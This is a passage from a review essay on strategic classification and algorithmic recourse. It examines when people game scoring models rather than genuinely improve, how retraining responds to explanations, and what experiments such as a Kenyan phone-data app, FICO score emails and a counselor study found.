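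Ordinary retraining can replace some of this experimental work. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, imagine a university where students' success correlates with the make of car their parents drive on visit day. If admissions reward expensive cars, families rent them, the correlation weakens, and the next model gives cars less weight. School grades keep their weight when admissions reward them, because students respond by working harder and then do better at university.

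The university learns only about features that people change. In one of Bechavod and colleagues' examples, the second of two features has twice the effect of the first, but the initial model favours the first. Everyone therefore changes the first feature, and a standard way of choosing among equally good fits then permanently sets the second feature's weight to zero. They propose putting extra weight on untested features.

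The changes must also be real. Bechavod and colleagues exclude deceitful changes, such as cheating on an exam, because they never affect the outcome, even when the feature they imitate does. This rules out the operator who edits an income field, and a lender who retrains on such entries learns nothing about how earning more affects the outcome.

### Choosing the explanation along with the rule

In Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez's model, a bank chooses its lending policy and its explanations together. Each rejected applicant receives one set of feature values that guarantees a loan, and knows neither the policy nor anyone else's explanation. The applicant makes the change if the gain in their chance of a loan is at least as large as the effort required. The bank recommends whichever available change the applicant would accept that has the highest probability of repayment, even if another takes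 less effort.

Finding the best set of explanations is computationally hard, but each extra explanation adds less than the one before. For a fixed policy, repeatedly adding the most useful remaining explanation therefore achieves at least 63% of the best possible value.

This kind of steering depends on applicants accepting the more demanding recommendation because they have not seen the easier one. An originator who has worked through several hundred files has probably seen it.

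The model also assumes that the probability of repayment for given features, P(y | x), stays the same after people change their features. Somebody who moves to new feature values becomes as likely to repay as people who had those values all along. This is plausible for the paper's own example, a customer who pays down credit card debt. But the assumption fails for the neglected machine, which is no sounder after somebody turns up the sensor reading. In effect, the assumption treats every feature as a cause feature and so rules out gaming by definition. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez acknowledge that it can fail when unobserved features matter, and leave the problem to future work. Shrivastava and colleagues still make the same assumption in 2026, partly because the designer then doesn't have to sort features into causes and non-causes.

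Vo, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Learning with Local Explanations as Feedback*, consider whether following an explanation can leave people worse off. In their insurance example, a response is "non-harmful" if the customer saves at least as much on the premium as the change costs. An explanation that approximates the model near the customer's present features can exaggerate the saving. A recommendation that names a specific change and the resulting premium avoids this, because the customer can compare the saving with the cost before acting. In a simulation of 100 customers, 49% of those who relied on an approximation ended up worse off. Specific recommendations harmed no customers, even though Vo and colleagues generated them at random.

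Counterfactual explanations are recommendations of this kind, so they pass the test, but they did less well on accuracy in another simulation. When Vo and colleagues trained the model and its recommendations together, the prediction error after people responded was less than a hundredth of the error with a fixed policy of counterfactual explanations.

The guarantee against harm is narrow because it accounts for the premium and the cost of the change but not for accidents. By this standard, a patient who stopped taking insulin to lower a predicted risk of kidney disease would be unharmed as long as the better score was worth the trouble, and so would an operator who profited from tampering with a sensor.

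### When manipulation is a gamble

People may also choose improvement because it is more likely to get them accepted. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025), people choose between manipulation, improvement and doing nothing. The effects of manipulation and improvement on the score are both uncertain, but improvement tends to raise it further and costs more. A person prefers improvement to manipulation when the extra chance of acceptance outweighs the extra cost.

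In an invented example, acceptance has a payoff of 1. Manipulation reduces the payoff by 0.1 and adds between 0 and 10 points, while improvement reduces it by 0.3 and adds between 0 and 20 points. All amounts within each range are equally likely.

| Points short of the threshold | Net gain from manipulation | Net gain from improvement | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Manipulation |
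| 6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Improvement |
| 15 | −0.1 | −0.05 | Neither |

If the firm raises the threshold by 4 points, the person who was 2 points short is now 6 points short and switches to improvement. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find that a firm that anticipates people's responses chooses a stricter threshold purely for profit, and that this steers unqualified people towards improvement. Qualified people with low scores can still manipulate, which suits the firm because it wants to accept them. But the stricter threshold also discourages some people from improving. In the invented example, somebody 12 points short would have improved under the old threshold and gives up under the new one. The model also overstates how well improvement works, since it assumes that everyone who tries it becomes qualified.

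Alhanouti and Naghizadeh do not model explanations, but a counterfactual explanation would weaken this kind of steering by removing the uncertainty about whether manipulation will work. A person 6 points short who manipulates blindly has a 40% chance of success. If the person learns from an explanation which edit closes the gap for the same 0.1, success is certain and the net gain rises to 0.9, compared with 0.7 for an equally certain improvement. In this example, the people closest to the threshold are also the most inclined to manipulate, and Freddie Mac sends its messages only on loans that are already close to passing.

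### A condition for operators

The people in these models change their own features, and a better outcome benefits them only through a better decision. *Population size effects on strategic classification dynamics* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2026) gives the payoffs in their simplest form. If a loan is worth b and the lender cannot detect faking, an unqualified applicant gets b − c_F by faking and b − c_I by improving, where c_F and c_I are the costs of each. Faking has the higher payoff because c_F is less than c_I.

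An operator may also face a penalty and may care how the case turns out. The condition below adds both to Couto and colleagues' payoffs; it is a new derivation and not a published result. Let c_G be the operator's cost of gaming, including any discomfort about doing it, and c_I the operator's cost of bringing about a real improvement. Let p be the expected penalty, which is the chance of discovery multiplied by everything the operator would then lose. Let v be the operator's stake, the value to them personally of the better outcome. Gaming brings b − c_G − p and improvement brings b − c_I + v, so the operator prefers gaming when

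c_G + p < c_I − v

For the neglected machine, tampering costs 2 and enough maintenance to pass costs 3 at the higher price. With no penalty, the operator tampers if the stake v is below 1 and does the maintenance if it is above 1. Since maintenance raises the chance of a sound machine from 8% to 50%, the stake reaches 1 when a sound machine is worth about 2.4 to the operator. If the factory discovers one case of tampering in ten, an operator with no stake does the maintenance only if they expect to lose more than 10 on discovery. If two false log entries at 0.1 each are enough to pass the machine, gaming costs only 0.2, and the stake and expected penalty together must exceed 2.8 for the operator to choose maintenance.

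The benefit b drops out of the condition, so a larger reward for each acceptance, such as a loan officer's bonus, does not change whether an operator prefers gaming or improvement. It makes both more attractive relative to leaving the case rejected. For example, an operator with no stake would leave the neglected machine alone at a reward of 1 but tamper with it at 2.5.

Deterring gaming does not necessarily produce improvement. With a reward of 2.5, no stake and an expected penalty of 1.5, the operator would lose 1 by tampering and 0.5 by doing maintenance, so they do neither and the machine fails, which is the right decision for a machine with an 8% chance of being sound.

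The operator often cannot bring about the improvement. A loan originator can suggest a smaller loan but cannot raise the borrower's income. If the borrower refuses the smaller loan, the originator can only game the inputs or let the application fail, and the size of the reward directly affects that choice.

The condition also depends on operators knowing which changes are real improvements. A clinician who wants to keep a patient healthy might read a counterfactual explanation as medical advice and stop the insulin. A larger stake in the patient's health would then make the mistake more likely.

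## What happens to the model when many people follow its explanations?

Developers usually refit a model from time to time on recent cases. If many people have followed its explanations, those cases include features that people changed because of the model. The refitted model may reject the people who followed the advice, accept even more of them, or change its decisions about people who never saw an explanation. The result depends on what people changed and how the developers learn the outcomes.

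Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out a general theory of models that influence the data they are later tested on. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Write θ for the model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of features and outcomes that results from using the model, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the model's loss on a case Z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it produces:

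PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other parameters would better fit the data that results from deploying it, so refitting on that data returns the same model.

The stable and optimal models can differ, as a simplified version of one of the paper's examples shows. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ, and the model predicts 0.5 + θ. A developer who fits the model before any prediction has influenced the coin chooses θ = 0.2 and predicts 70%. Using this model raises the true chance to 74%, the next refit raises it to 74.8%, and the process settles at the stable model, θ = 0.25, where the predicted and true chances are both 75%. The optimal model has θ = 1/3 and predicts 83%, although the true chance is only 77%. Its average squared error is slightly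 lower (0.183 against 0.188) because pushing the coin further towards heads makes it easier to predict. An optimal model therefore need not be well calibrated, and neither criterion measures whether the outcomes are good for anyone.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if changes in the model shift the data only slightly. The condition is ε < γ/β, where ε is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the parameters, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. When people respond more strongly than this, retraining may never converge. In one extreme example, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 whenever it predicts less, so the retrained model alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. Under similar conditions on the loss and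 the data, stable and optimal models lie close together.

Perdomo and colleagues model strategic classification, a special case, by pairing people's new features with their original outcomes. Every change in features is therefore gaming, but the developer still sees the true outcome of every case.

### When a refit reverses the acceptance

According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, recourse advice is supposed to leave the relation between features and outcome, P(y | x), unchanged. In 2025 König and colleagues worked out what happens when that relation does change. They call advice performatively valid if the refitted model still accepts everyone who followed the advice and would then have been accepted by the original model. This must hold however much of the new data comes from people who followed the advice. They assume that the refitted model is the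 best possible one for the mixture of old and new cases, and that the threshold stays the same.

Advice passes this test if, among people with the same features, those who acted on an explanation are as likely to have a good outcome as those who did not. Refitting the model should then not change how it treats the features. König and colleagues proved that, if there are no hidden common causes, advice can become invalid for only two reasons. One is that it tells people to change an effect feature, such as the number of GitHub commits, which becomes less informative once many people change it.

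Advice to change a cause can also fail if effect features influenced who received the advice or what it recommended. In König and colleagues' example, half of all applicants have a degree. An applicant's autonomy, which the employer cannot observe, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and people without one need more than 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among people without a degree, only the qualified are.

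| Applicant | Share qualified | Original decision |
|---|---|---|
| No degree, no GitHub activity | 0% | Reject |
| No degree, GitHub activity | 100% | Accept |
| Degree, GitHub activity | 55% | Accept |

The rejected applicants all have autonomy below 0.55. If they get a degree, only the 18% with autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55 become qualified. These new degree holders all gain GitHub activity too, so they look the same to the model as other degree holders. Once they make up 20% of that group, the qualified share falls from 55% to about 48%. The refitted model then rejects the whole group, including people who had a degree from the start. The degree does help, but the applicants' missing GitHub activity had been a sign of low autonomy, and the model can no longer see it in their new features.

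König and colleagues give two conditions, either of which keeps advice to act only on causes valid. The first is that the hidden influences are drawn afresh each time, as when a psychiatric patient's risk of self-harm depends partly on the day's weather. The second is that the features provide as much information about the hidden influences after the action as before. The machine meets the second condition because the sensor reading minus maintenance always equals luck plus measurement error, and maintenance changes neither.

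They then simulated five artificial settings and one based on real college data, with first-year grades as the outcome. Each setting had one cause feature and one effect feature, with costs that made the effect feature more attractive to change. Everyone followed the advice, and a third of the data for the refit came from people who had done so. The table shows how the refit changed these people's acceptance rate, in percentage points.

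| Setting | Plain counterfactual explanation | Causal recourse | Improvement-focused recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, additive noise | −94 | −90 to −93 | 0 |
| Linear, multiplicative noise | −85 | −85 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, additive noise | −88 | −87 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, multiplicative noise | −1 | −1 to −16 | 0 |
| Cubic | −98 | −98 | 0 |
| College grades | −81 | −79 to −81 | 0 |

The acceptance rates fell because the features no longer predicted outcomes as well. In the nonlinear setting with additive noise, people who had followed a plain counterfactual explanation or causal recourse were between about 70 and 100 percentage points less likely to have a good outcome than others with the same features. With multiplicative noise, the average gap was only 12 to 16 points, and refitting the model reversed few acceptances. Changing an effect feature therefore always distorts the data, but sometimes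 too little to change decisions.

Improvement-focused recourse kept working because it changed only the cause. In nearly every setting, those who followed it did as well as others with the same features, and in the cubic setting those who followed the individualised version did better. These results assume a correct causal model and honest changes. The degree example also shows how the subpopulation version can fail. It ignores an applicant's GitHub activity, which a degree could affect, so it estimates the chance of becoming qualified at 55% and recommends the degree if the target is 50%. The individualised version takes the missing activity into account and estimates the chance at 18%, so it does not recommend the degree at the same target.

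### The machine after a refit

Suppose operators raise the sensor reading of every failing machine by just enough to pass, and the factory later learns the true condition of all its machines. If it refits a linear model by least squares, the estimate of soundness changes from 0.5M + 0.5S to about

M + 0.48S − 0.47

The new model gives maintenance about twice as much weight as the sensor. The neglected machine, with M = −1 and a sensor turned up to 1, now gets an estimate of about −1 and fails again. König and colleagues find a similar shift in the psychiatric example with the same equations. Once patients learn to give better answers in the daily examination, the refitted model relies more on their general risk score.

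The refit also changes which action an operator would prefer. The table shows the cost of getting the untouched machine (M = −1, S = −1) to pass when maintenance costs 3 per unit.

| Action | Cost under the original model | Cost under the refitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the sensor | 2 | 4.1 |
| Maintenance | 3 | 3.9 |

A single refit has made honest work the cheaper option, but the model now rejects some machines that are probably sound. For example, a machine with average maintenance (M = 0) and an honest reading of 0.5 passed before the refit and now fails, though it has a 64% chance of being sound. If the factory doesn't run or test the machines it rejects, it will never find out that many of them were sound, and later refits cannot correct the mistake.

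The operators who tampered may lose nothing, because their machines have already passed. The stricter model mostly affects whoever brings the next machine, so it does less to deter tampering.

Advice can also stop working even if nobody refits the model. A university with a fixed number of places has to raise its cut-off when many applicants reach last year's score. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, proposes accounting for this rise when choosing whom to advise and what score to recommend. In experiments, giving each person their own target could get more rejected applicants accepted than a common target, but it required more effort. The method assumes that the relation between features and qualification stays fixed, which rules out gaming. If some applicants do game the model, any who get in this way take places from others.

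### Error can rise even when people improve

In *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) studied how advice affects a model's error rate before the model is refitted. They compared two extremes. In the "compliant" case, people who change their features become as likely to have a good outcome as people who already had those features. In the "defiant" case, which is gaming, their chance of a good outcome stays the same.

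If the model was the best possible one for the original population, advice provably raises its error rate in both the compliant and the defiant case. The model is rarely wrong about people it rejects with near certainty. When these people follow counterfactual explanations, they move to the decision boundary, where the model accepts them and, even in the compliant case, half of them have bad outcomes. In an example with two overlapping groups of equal size, the error rate starts at roughly 10%. When everyone the model rejects follows the advice, the error rate rises to 31% in the compliant case and to 50% in the defiant case, where the model accepts everybody.

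Fokkema and colleagues call recourse harmful whenever it raises the error rate, which is a narrow measure of harm. Someone whose chance of repaying a loan rises from 10% to 50% is better off in an important way, even if the model makes more mistakes about people like them. In the example, the share of people with a good outcome would rise from 50% to about 69% in the compliant version and stay at 50% in the defiant version. A rise in the error rate after people start following explanations is therefore not enough to show that they are gaming the model. An overseer would also need to know whether outcomes had improved.

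A designer who expects people to follow the advice can raise the threshold to cancel the effect, as in strategic classification. If people do follow it, the same people get loans as before, but some of them must first become safer borrowers, which can lower the error rate.

In experiments that assumed people would follow the explanations, the error rate rose for all ten classifiers on two of three artificial data sets. The clearest exception was a linear model on circular data, where the error fell from 52% to 36% because the model had been so poor to begin with. With plain counterfactual explanations on census data, the error rose from 18% to 76% for one classifier but fell from 15% to 5% for another. Fokkema and colleagues had no real outcomes for people who had changed their features, so they drew outcomes from a separate model's estimates.

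### Designing the model and the advice together

Avasarala and colleagues tried to anticipate people's responses while fitting the model. Their model gives each case a linear score with weights w, and people choose the action that raises their score the most after subtracting its cost. With quadratic costs, the best action has a simple formula:

a* = (κ/2) C⁻¹ G_x w

The matrix C describes how hard each feature is to change, and G_x describes how a change in one feature carries over to others, for example from income to savings. A larger κ makes every change easier. People therefore put most effort into easy changes that raise the score a lot, including through their effects on other features. The formula does not include an action's effect on the true outcome, so people in this model pursue the score, and any real improvement is a by-product of the weights the designer chooses.

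Avasarala and colleagues show that repeated refitting converges if κ < γ/(βΛ), where Λ grows with the strength of the causal effects and falls as change becomes harder. This applies Perdomo and colleagues' condition to recourse. Retraining is less certain to converge when people can change more easily and the changes spread further.

In a partly simulated loan problem with seven features, full refitting converged for small values of κ but not for 5, 10 or 15. On the Taiwanese credit card records, it converged within a few rounds at every value tested. In both cases, the theory guaranteed convergence only for κ up to about 10⁻⁸, so it does little to predict when retraining works in practice. A more gradual method, which adjusts the weights slightly after each round, made steadily smaller changes on both data sets. The resulting models had lower prediction error than a model that ignored people's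 responses, and the advantage grew with κ.

The credit results do not show that anyone would repay more reliably. Avasarala and colleagues replaced the recorded defaults with probabilities from a logistic regression on the same features, and they derived the effect of each change from a causal graph they assumed. Their main settings also treat a client's credit limit as ten times easier to change than the client's payment history, although the bank sets the limit.

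### Retraining without true outcomes

In *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse*, Altmeyer, Dobiczek and colleagues (2023) simulated 50 rounds of advice and retraining. In each round, 5% of the people in the rejected class followed a counterfactual explanation, and the model then trained on the changed data. The decision boundary moved towards the people the model had originally rejected, so later applicants needed smaller changes to pass. In König and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the refitted model usually rejected most of the people who had followed gaming advice.

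Much of the difference comes from how the two studies labeled people who followed the advice. König and colleagues calculated each person's true outcome, while Altmeyer and colleagues assumed that every outcome was good, which they list as a limitation. Their model therefore learned from each successful change that people with those features were good cases. They point out that in a real bank, this would mean lending to more people who were less creditworthy on average.

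They measured accuracy with the F-score on a separate test sample of people who never received advice. The F-score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses good cases or accepts bad ones. On artificial data with overlapping classes, it fell by 0.05 to 0.10 on average even with the least damaging advice methods, and the original and final models disagreed about up to nearly 25% of people. On credit card data, the largest average fall was more than 0.10. When the classes were easy to separate, accuracy hardly changed.

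Altmeyer and colleagues reduced these shifts by requiring a higher score or by steering people towards the features of a typical accepted case. This may help when people really change, because it takes them further past the boundary. It protects less against an operator, who can enter the figures of a typical accepted case as easily as those of a borderline one.

In the machine example, a bad label can hide the problem completely. If the factory never took its machines apart and recorded the sensor reading as their true condition, a refit would put all the weight on the sensor and none on maintenance. The model's measured error would then be zero however much operators tampered. On the recorded data, the model would be both performatively stable and performatively optimal, even though the neglected machine would still have only an 8% chance of being sound.

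Similar labels could arise elsewhere. A hospital might count visitors as uninfected because they showed no symptoms at the door. A mortgage lender can take years to learn who repays. In the meantime, a reviewer who judges a loan by whether its file is in order relies on the same entries that the originator may have edited. Checking the model against such records cannot reveal gaming, because the same edit changes both the model's input and the record used to check its output.

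A few true outcomes can correct the model if developers keep them separate from the other labels. Suppose the factory takes apart a random tenth of its machines to inspect them and uses sensor readings as labels for the rest. A refit on all the records gives the sensor a weight of about 0.95 and maintenance only 0.1, because the false labels far outnumber the true ones. Apart from sampling error, a refit on the inspected tenth alone would give the same weights as inspecting every machine, 0.48 for the sensor and 1 for maintenance.

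## Do people who are shown how a model decides game it in experiments?

A few experiments have measured how people respond to an explanation, whereas researchers in the retraining studies decided the response in advance. In one experiment, described in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023) built a smartphone app in Nairobi that paid people according to what it inferred from their phone use. They modeled it on Kenya's digital lenders, which set credit limits from the same kind of data. Those lenders already had trouble with gaming. Bloomberg reported that one fraudster studied a lender's approvals for months with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day.

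### Paying people to look like high earners

The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners and asked them to keep the app on their phones for about 16 weeks. It extracted more than 1,000 features from their calls, texts, battery use and other activity. Each week, the app assigned every participant a payment rule. In control weeks, the payment did not depend on how people used their phones. In other weeks, a simple rule rewarded one randomly chosen behavior, for example with 12 Kenyan shillings for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings. In the last part of the study, participants were given challenges that paid up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as having a certain characteristic, such as a high income. The average payout for the income challenge was a little over $3.

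Some participants learned only the target and the reward. Others also saw how much each behavior would raise or lower their payment, along with a calculator to work out their earnings.

A week of phone use does not change anyone's income, so every response to the income challenge was gaming. The app also invited people to game the rule and did not penalize them for it. The experiment can therefore show whether seeing the rule helps people game it, but not how they choose between gaming and improvement, or whether they would game a rule they thought was wrong.

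There is suggestive evidence that people game a rule when they are shown it. The standard rule rewarded people for making more calls and sending fewer texts. Compared with control weeks, participants who saw the rule made 13.7 more calls and sent 17.5 fewer texts. Both changes were in the rewarded direction, but only the rise in calls was statistically significant, and only at the 10% level. Participants who did not see the rule made 4.7 fewer calls and sent 12.5 more texts, the opposite of what it rewarded, though neither change was significant.

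### Which behaviors were cheap to fake

The simple rules showed which behaviors people could change most easily. For each cent of reward, the number of texts sent rose 49 times as much as the number of different people called during working hours. Assuming that the cost of changing a behavior grows with the square of the change, Björkegren and colleagues estimated that sending ten extra texts in a week costs a typical participant the equivalent of about 2 US cents. Ten extra outgoing calls cost about 24 cents and ten extra incoming calls about 56 cents. More complicated measures, such as how much someone's texting varied from day to day, were harder to manipulate than simple totals.

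Some of the best predictors, including the phone's average battery level, were also among the easiest to change. The researchers then asked 171 people, among them academics, research assistants and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The costs of changing behavior implied by their predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs and were generally too low. A designer who relies on judgment to identify gameable features will therefore make many mistakes.

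### Training a rule to expect manipulation

Ordinary regression chooses an intercept α and weights β that minimise the squared gap between the desired payment y and the rule's payment, α + β·x, where x is a person's usual behavior. Björkegren and colleagues replaced x with the behavior they expected once the rule was in use:

minimise Σ (y − α − β·(x + C⁻¹β))²

C contains the estimated costs of changing each behavior. The added term C⁻¹β is the best response to the rule, and it changes each behavior by its weight divided by its cost. The standard income rule, for example, subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.625 cents for each call made. At the estimated costs, a typical participant would do best to send about 11 fewer texts and make 1.3 more calls.

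If everyone had changed their behavior by the same amount, the designer could have corrected for it by adjusting the intercept. But some people could fake more easily than others, and someone at the 90th percentile of ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Once texts affected payment, the number of texts reflected skill at faking as well as income, so it became a worse predictor of income.

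The adjusted rule therefore cut the deduction for each text sent to 0.107 cents. It also ignored incoming texts, added a small deduction for evening texts and kept most of the reward for calls, at 0.542 cents. The method can also increase the weight on an easily faked behavior if the people it is meant to select are better at faking it, because the faking is then informative.

### How much accuracy disclosure cost

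Across the characteristics tested, showing people the rules reduced the performance of standard rules by 17% on average and adjusted rules by 6%. When participants could see the rules, the adjusted ones performed 12% better than the standard ones.

The effect was much smaller for the two main targets, income and performance on an intelligence test. Error here is the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it would have paid based on the targets' true values. For standard rules, disclosure raised this error from $4.22 to $4.36, or about 3%. For adjusted rules, the error hardly changed, from $4.22 to $4.19. The 17% figure therefore depends heavily on the other targets.

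Each condition in the two-target comparison included only 154 to 166 participant-weeks. The models were also weak, with ordinary phone use explaining about 3% of the variation in income. They had little accuracy to lose, so disclosure might reduce a better model's accuracy more.

The Kenyan participants also had more information than a single counterfactual explanation would give them. They had the full rule and a calculator, so they could test as many changes as they liked. That made them more like loan originators who can resubmit a file than applicants with one rejection letter.

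### People often misuse the weights

People can see how a model works and still not find the best response to it. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) asked 100 Americans to advise a relative who was applying to college. Participants saw a bar chart of the weights an AI system gave either two or four features, such as a résumé and a cover letter, and divided 10 hours of work among the features. Each of the first four hours on a feature added 5 points to it, each of the next four added 2.5, and each hour after that added 1.

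| Features and weights | Participants | Found the best allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Two, similar weights | 27 | 21 |
| Four, similar weights | 25 | 14 |
| Two, unequal weights | 24 | 5 |
| Four, unequal weights | 24 | 1 |

When the features had unequal weights, people usually spent too little time on the most important one. With four features, the average shortfall was 4.1 hours. In that group, 18 of the 24 people put time into a LinkedIn profile, where any time was a mistake. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites work by Ebrahimi and colleagues as evidence that people's manipulation departs substantially from the rational model.

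Ebrahimi and colleagues show mathematically that the institution using a model can do worse when people misjudge the model's weights, because qualified people may fall short of the threshold while unqualified people overshoot it.

Participants could not choose between improving and faking. An hour spent on a résumé could mean gaining experience or describing it more impressively, and the task did not distinguish the two. The study therefore shows how well people pursue a score, but not whether they prefer to improve or fake. Because so many people got the calculation wrong, a counterfactual explanation, which spares them that step, might have a stronger effect than a list of weights.

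### Counterfactual explanations compared with reason codes

*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) compared counterfactual explanations with reason codes, which name features that counted heavily in a decision. Lenders use lists of reason codes in credit scoring. The lists rank the features by importance but do not state how much any of them would have to change.

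Participants acted as career counselors for students whose internship applications a model had rejected. Each student had between zero and five stars in each of four skills. The counselor could choose up to four courses over three semesters, and each course added one star to a skill. A counterfactual explanation gave a set of star ratings that the model would have accepted, while reason codes listed the three most important skills in order.

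The counselors aimed to get the student accepted on reapplying and to have them ready to reapply as soon as possible, because a long delay could lead to eviction and dropping out. The model did not account for the deadline or the course timetable. In "aligned" cases, students could complete the recommended courses in two semesters. In "misaligned" cases, the recommended courses took three semesters, although a different plan would have been accepted after two.

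Every participant used both formats in an experiment. The table shows the average results, and the average number of semesters includes only plans that the model accepted. An effect size of 0.1 is conventionally small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

| Experiment | Measure | Alternative format | Reason codes | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one counterfactual (100 people) | Accepted | 78.5% | 77.2% | 0.06, not significant |
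| | Semesters, aligned | 2.00 | 2.08 | 0.38 |
| | Semesters, misaligned | 2.90 | 2.47 | 0.61 |
| 2: bar chart of weights (100 people) | Accepted | 81.0% | 79.2% | 0.13, not significant |
| | Semesters, aligned | 2.09 | 2.06 | 0.08, not significant |
| | Semesters, misaligned | 2.62 | 2.52 | 0.27 |
| 3: two counterfactuals (102 people) | Accepted | 88.1% | 72.3% | 0.51 |
| | Semesters, both aligned | 2.00 | 2.01 | 0.10, not significant |
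| | Semesters, one aligned | 2.13 | 2.34 | 0.44 |
| | Semesters, both misaligned | 2.95 | 2.36 | 0.75 |

A single counterfactual explanation did not get more students accepted than reason codes did. Participants made slightly faster plans when the counterfactual suited the timetable. When it didn't, most followed it anyway and the student lost a semester. Showing two counterfactuals raised acceptance. It also helped when one of them suited the timetable, because people tended to pick that one. When neither did, the plans were again slower. Some participants felt they had no choice but to follow one of the two examples, even though a faster plan existed.

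Participants earned 5 cents for an accepted plan that took two semesters and 1 cent for one that took three, so they had a small financial reason to look for the faster plan. Judging from the averages, in the misaligned cases of the first experiment they earned roughly 1.4 cents per accepted plan with a counterfactual explanation and 3.1 cents with reason codes. The incentive therefore does not explain why people followed the slower advice. The delay is easier to defend in the third experiment, because people who followed the counterfactuals were also more likely to get the student accepted.

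The participants' comments suggest that the format affected what they paid attention to. After the last task, Upadhyay and colleagues asked them how they had chosen the courses. Most participants given a counterfactual explanation focused on getting the student accepted and closely copied the recommended changes. Those given reason codes mentioned time more often, and many skipped the most important skill when its courses came too late. One participant wrote that reason codes feel "more like advice". Still, about three quarters of participants in the first and third experiments preferred the counterfactual format, mainly because it was specific. The comments are weaker evidence than the plans because each person described only one task and a single researcher sorted the answers.

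This narrowing of attention matters because overseers often have information the model lacks, such as a borrower's plan to leave a job, and are valuable partly because they can use it. If a counterfactual explanation directs an overseer's attention to the model's requirements, the overseer may overlook this other information, even without intending to game the model.

But nobody in these experiments falsified anything. The counselors chose courses that would really add to a student's skills, and they could not edit a résumé. The researchers did not measure whether the accepted students would make better interns. The results therefore support the claim that people follow counterfactual explanations, but they do not show that people enter false inputs or that the predicted outcome fails to improve.

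The effect may also depend on whether people are trying to meet a model's criteria, as the counselors were, or judging whether the model is right. Upadhyay and colleagues contrast their findings with a study by Lee and Chew, whose participants were doing the latter. Clinicians and laypeople judged a physical condition with the help of an AI system, and they relied less on its wrong assessments when they saw counterfactual explanations than when they saw feature-based ones.

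### Better payment behavior after seeing a credit score

The strongest evidence that feedback from a model can lead to improvement comes from American student loans. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2019) studied 406,994 customers of the lender Sallie Mae. All could log in to see their FICO score, a widely used credit score, and two reason codes. The lender randomly chose about 90% of them to receive quarterly emails saying that the score was available.

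After a year, 17.5% of borrowers in the control group had recently been at least 30 days late on a payment. Among those who received emails, the rate was 0.7 percentage points (about 4%) lower, and the average credit score was 0.7 points higher. These effects are small partly because the emails raised the share of people who looked at their score by only 8 percentage points. If the emails worked only by getting people to look, those who looked because of them became 9 percentage points less likely to pay late, and their scores rose by about 8 points.

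The reduction in late payments was largest, at 3.2 percentage points, among borrowers who started with scores between 600 and 638. Across the whole group, the reduction was no longer statistically significant after two years, but the gain in credit scores largely persisted.

Paying on time raises a FICO score, 35% of which is based on payment history. It is also what lenders want, so borrowers who acted on this part of the score improved their actual conduct. Homonoff and colleagues found little sign that borrowers tried to raise their scores in other ways. The share of available credit that borrowers used did not change significantly, and a slight rise in the number of accounts was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

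The borrowers' situation favored real improvement over gaming. Lenders report payments to the credit bureau, so a borrower cannot type in a better record. A minimum payment of 1% to 4% of the balance is usually enough to avoid a late mark, and it saves the borrower late fees. An operator who can edit the payment field and does not pay the fees has much less reason to improve the record honestly.

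It is also unclear how much the explanation contributed, because the researchers could not fully separate the effect of the reason codes from that of the score. Their evidence suggests that the codes were not the only cause. In a follow-up survey, borrowers who had received the emails were less likely to overestimate their score but no better at identifying actions that would raise it. They may have benefited mostly from learning their score. Only 3,511 people answered the survey, so the evidence for this interpretation is weaker than the evidence for the effect on payments.

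### Which comparisons are missing

The four sets of experiments differ in what people saw, what they could change and what they gained by it.

| Study | Information compared | What people could do | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Björkegren and colleagues | Hidden rule or full rule | Fake a characteristic | Cash for looking like the target |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues | Two or four weights, similar or unequal | Divide up effort | Hourly pay |
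| Upadhyay and colleagues | Reason codes, bar charts, and one or two counterfactuals | Plan real courses for someone else | Small bonus for fast acceptance |
| Homonoff and colleagues | Emails or no emails about a score with reason codes | Change their own finances | Better credit and fewer fees |

Only Upadhyay and colleagues compared counterfactual explanations with other formats, and their participants had no way to fake an input. The Kenya experiment compared a hidden rule with a fully disclosed one, and participants could respond to its income challenge only by faking. None of these experiments tests whether counterfactual explanations lead to more faking than reason codes do when both faking and real improvement are possible.

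The four studies also did not vary the incentives that matter most for operators: the chance of being caught, the penalty for a false entry and the participant's stake in the real outcome. The Kenyan study did vary the payment for single behaviors, and found that responses grew roughly in proportion to it, with some evidence of diminishing returns. The counselors in Upadhyay and colleagues' study acted for somebody else, as a loan officer does, but they faced no penalty and could not alter the record.

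## Do professionals who operate scoring systems game the inputs?

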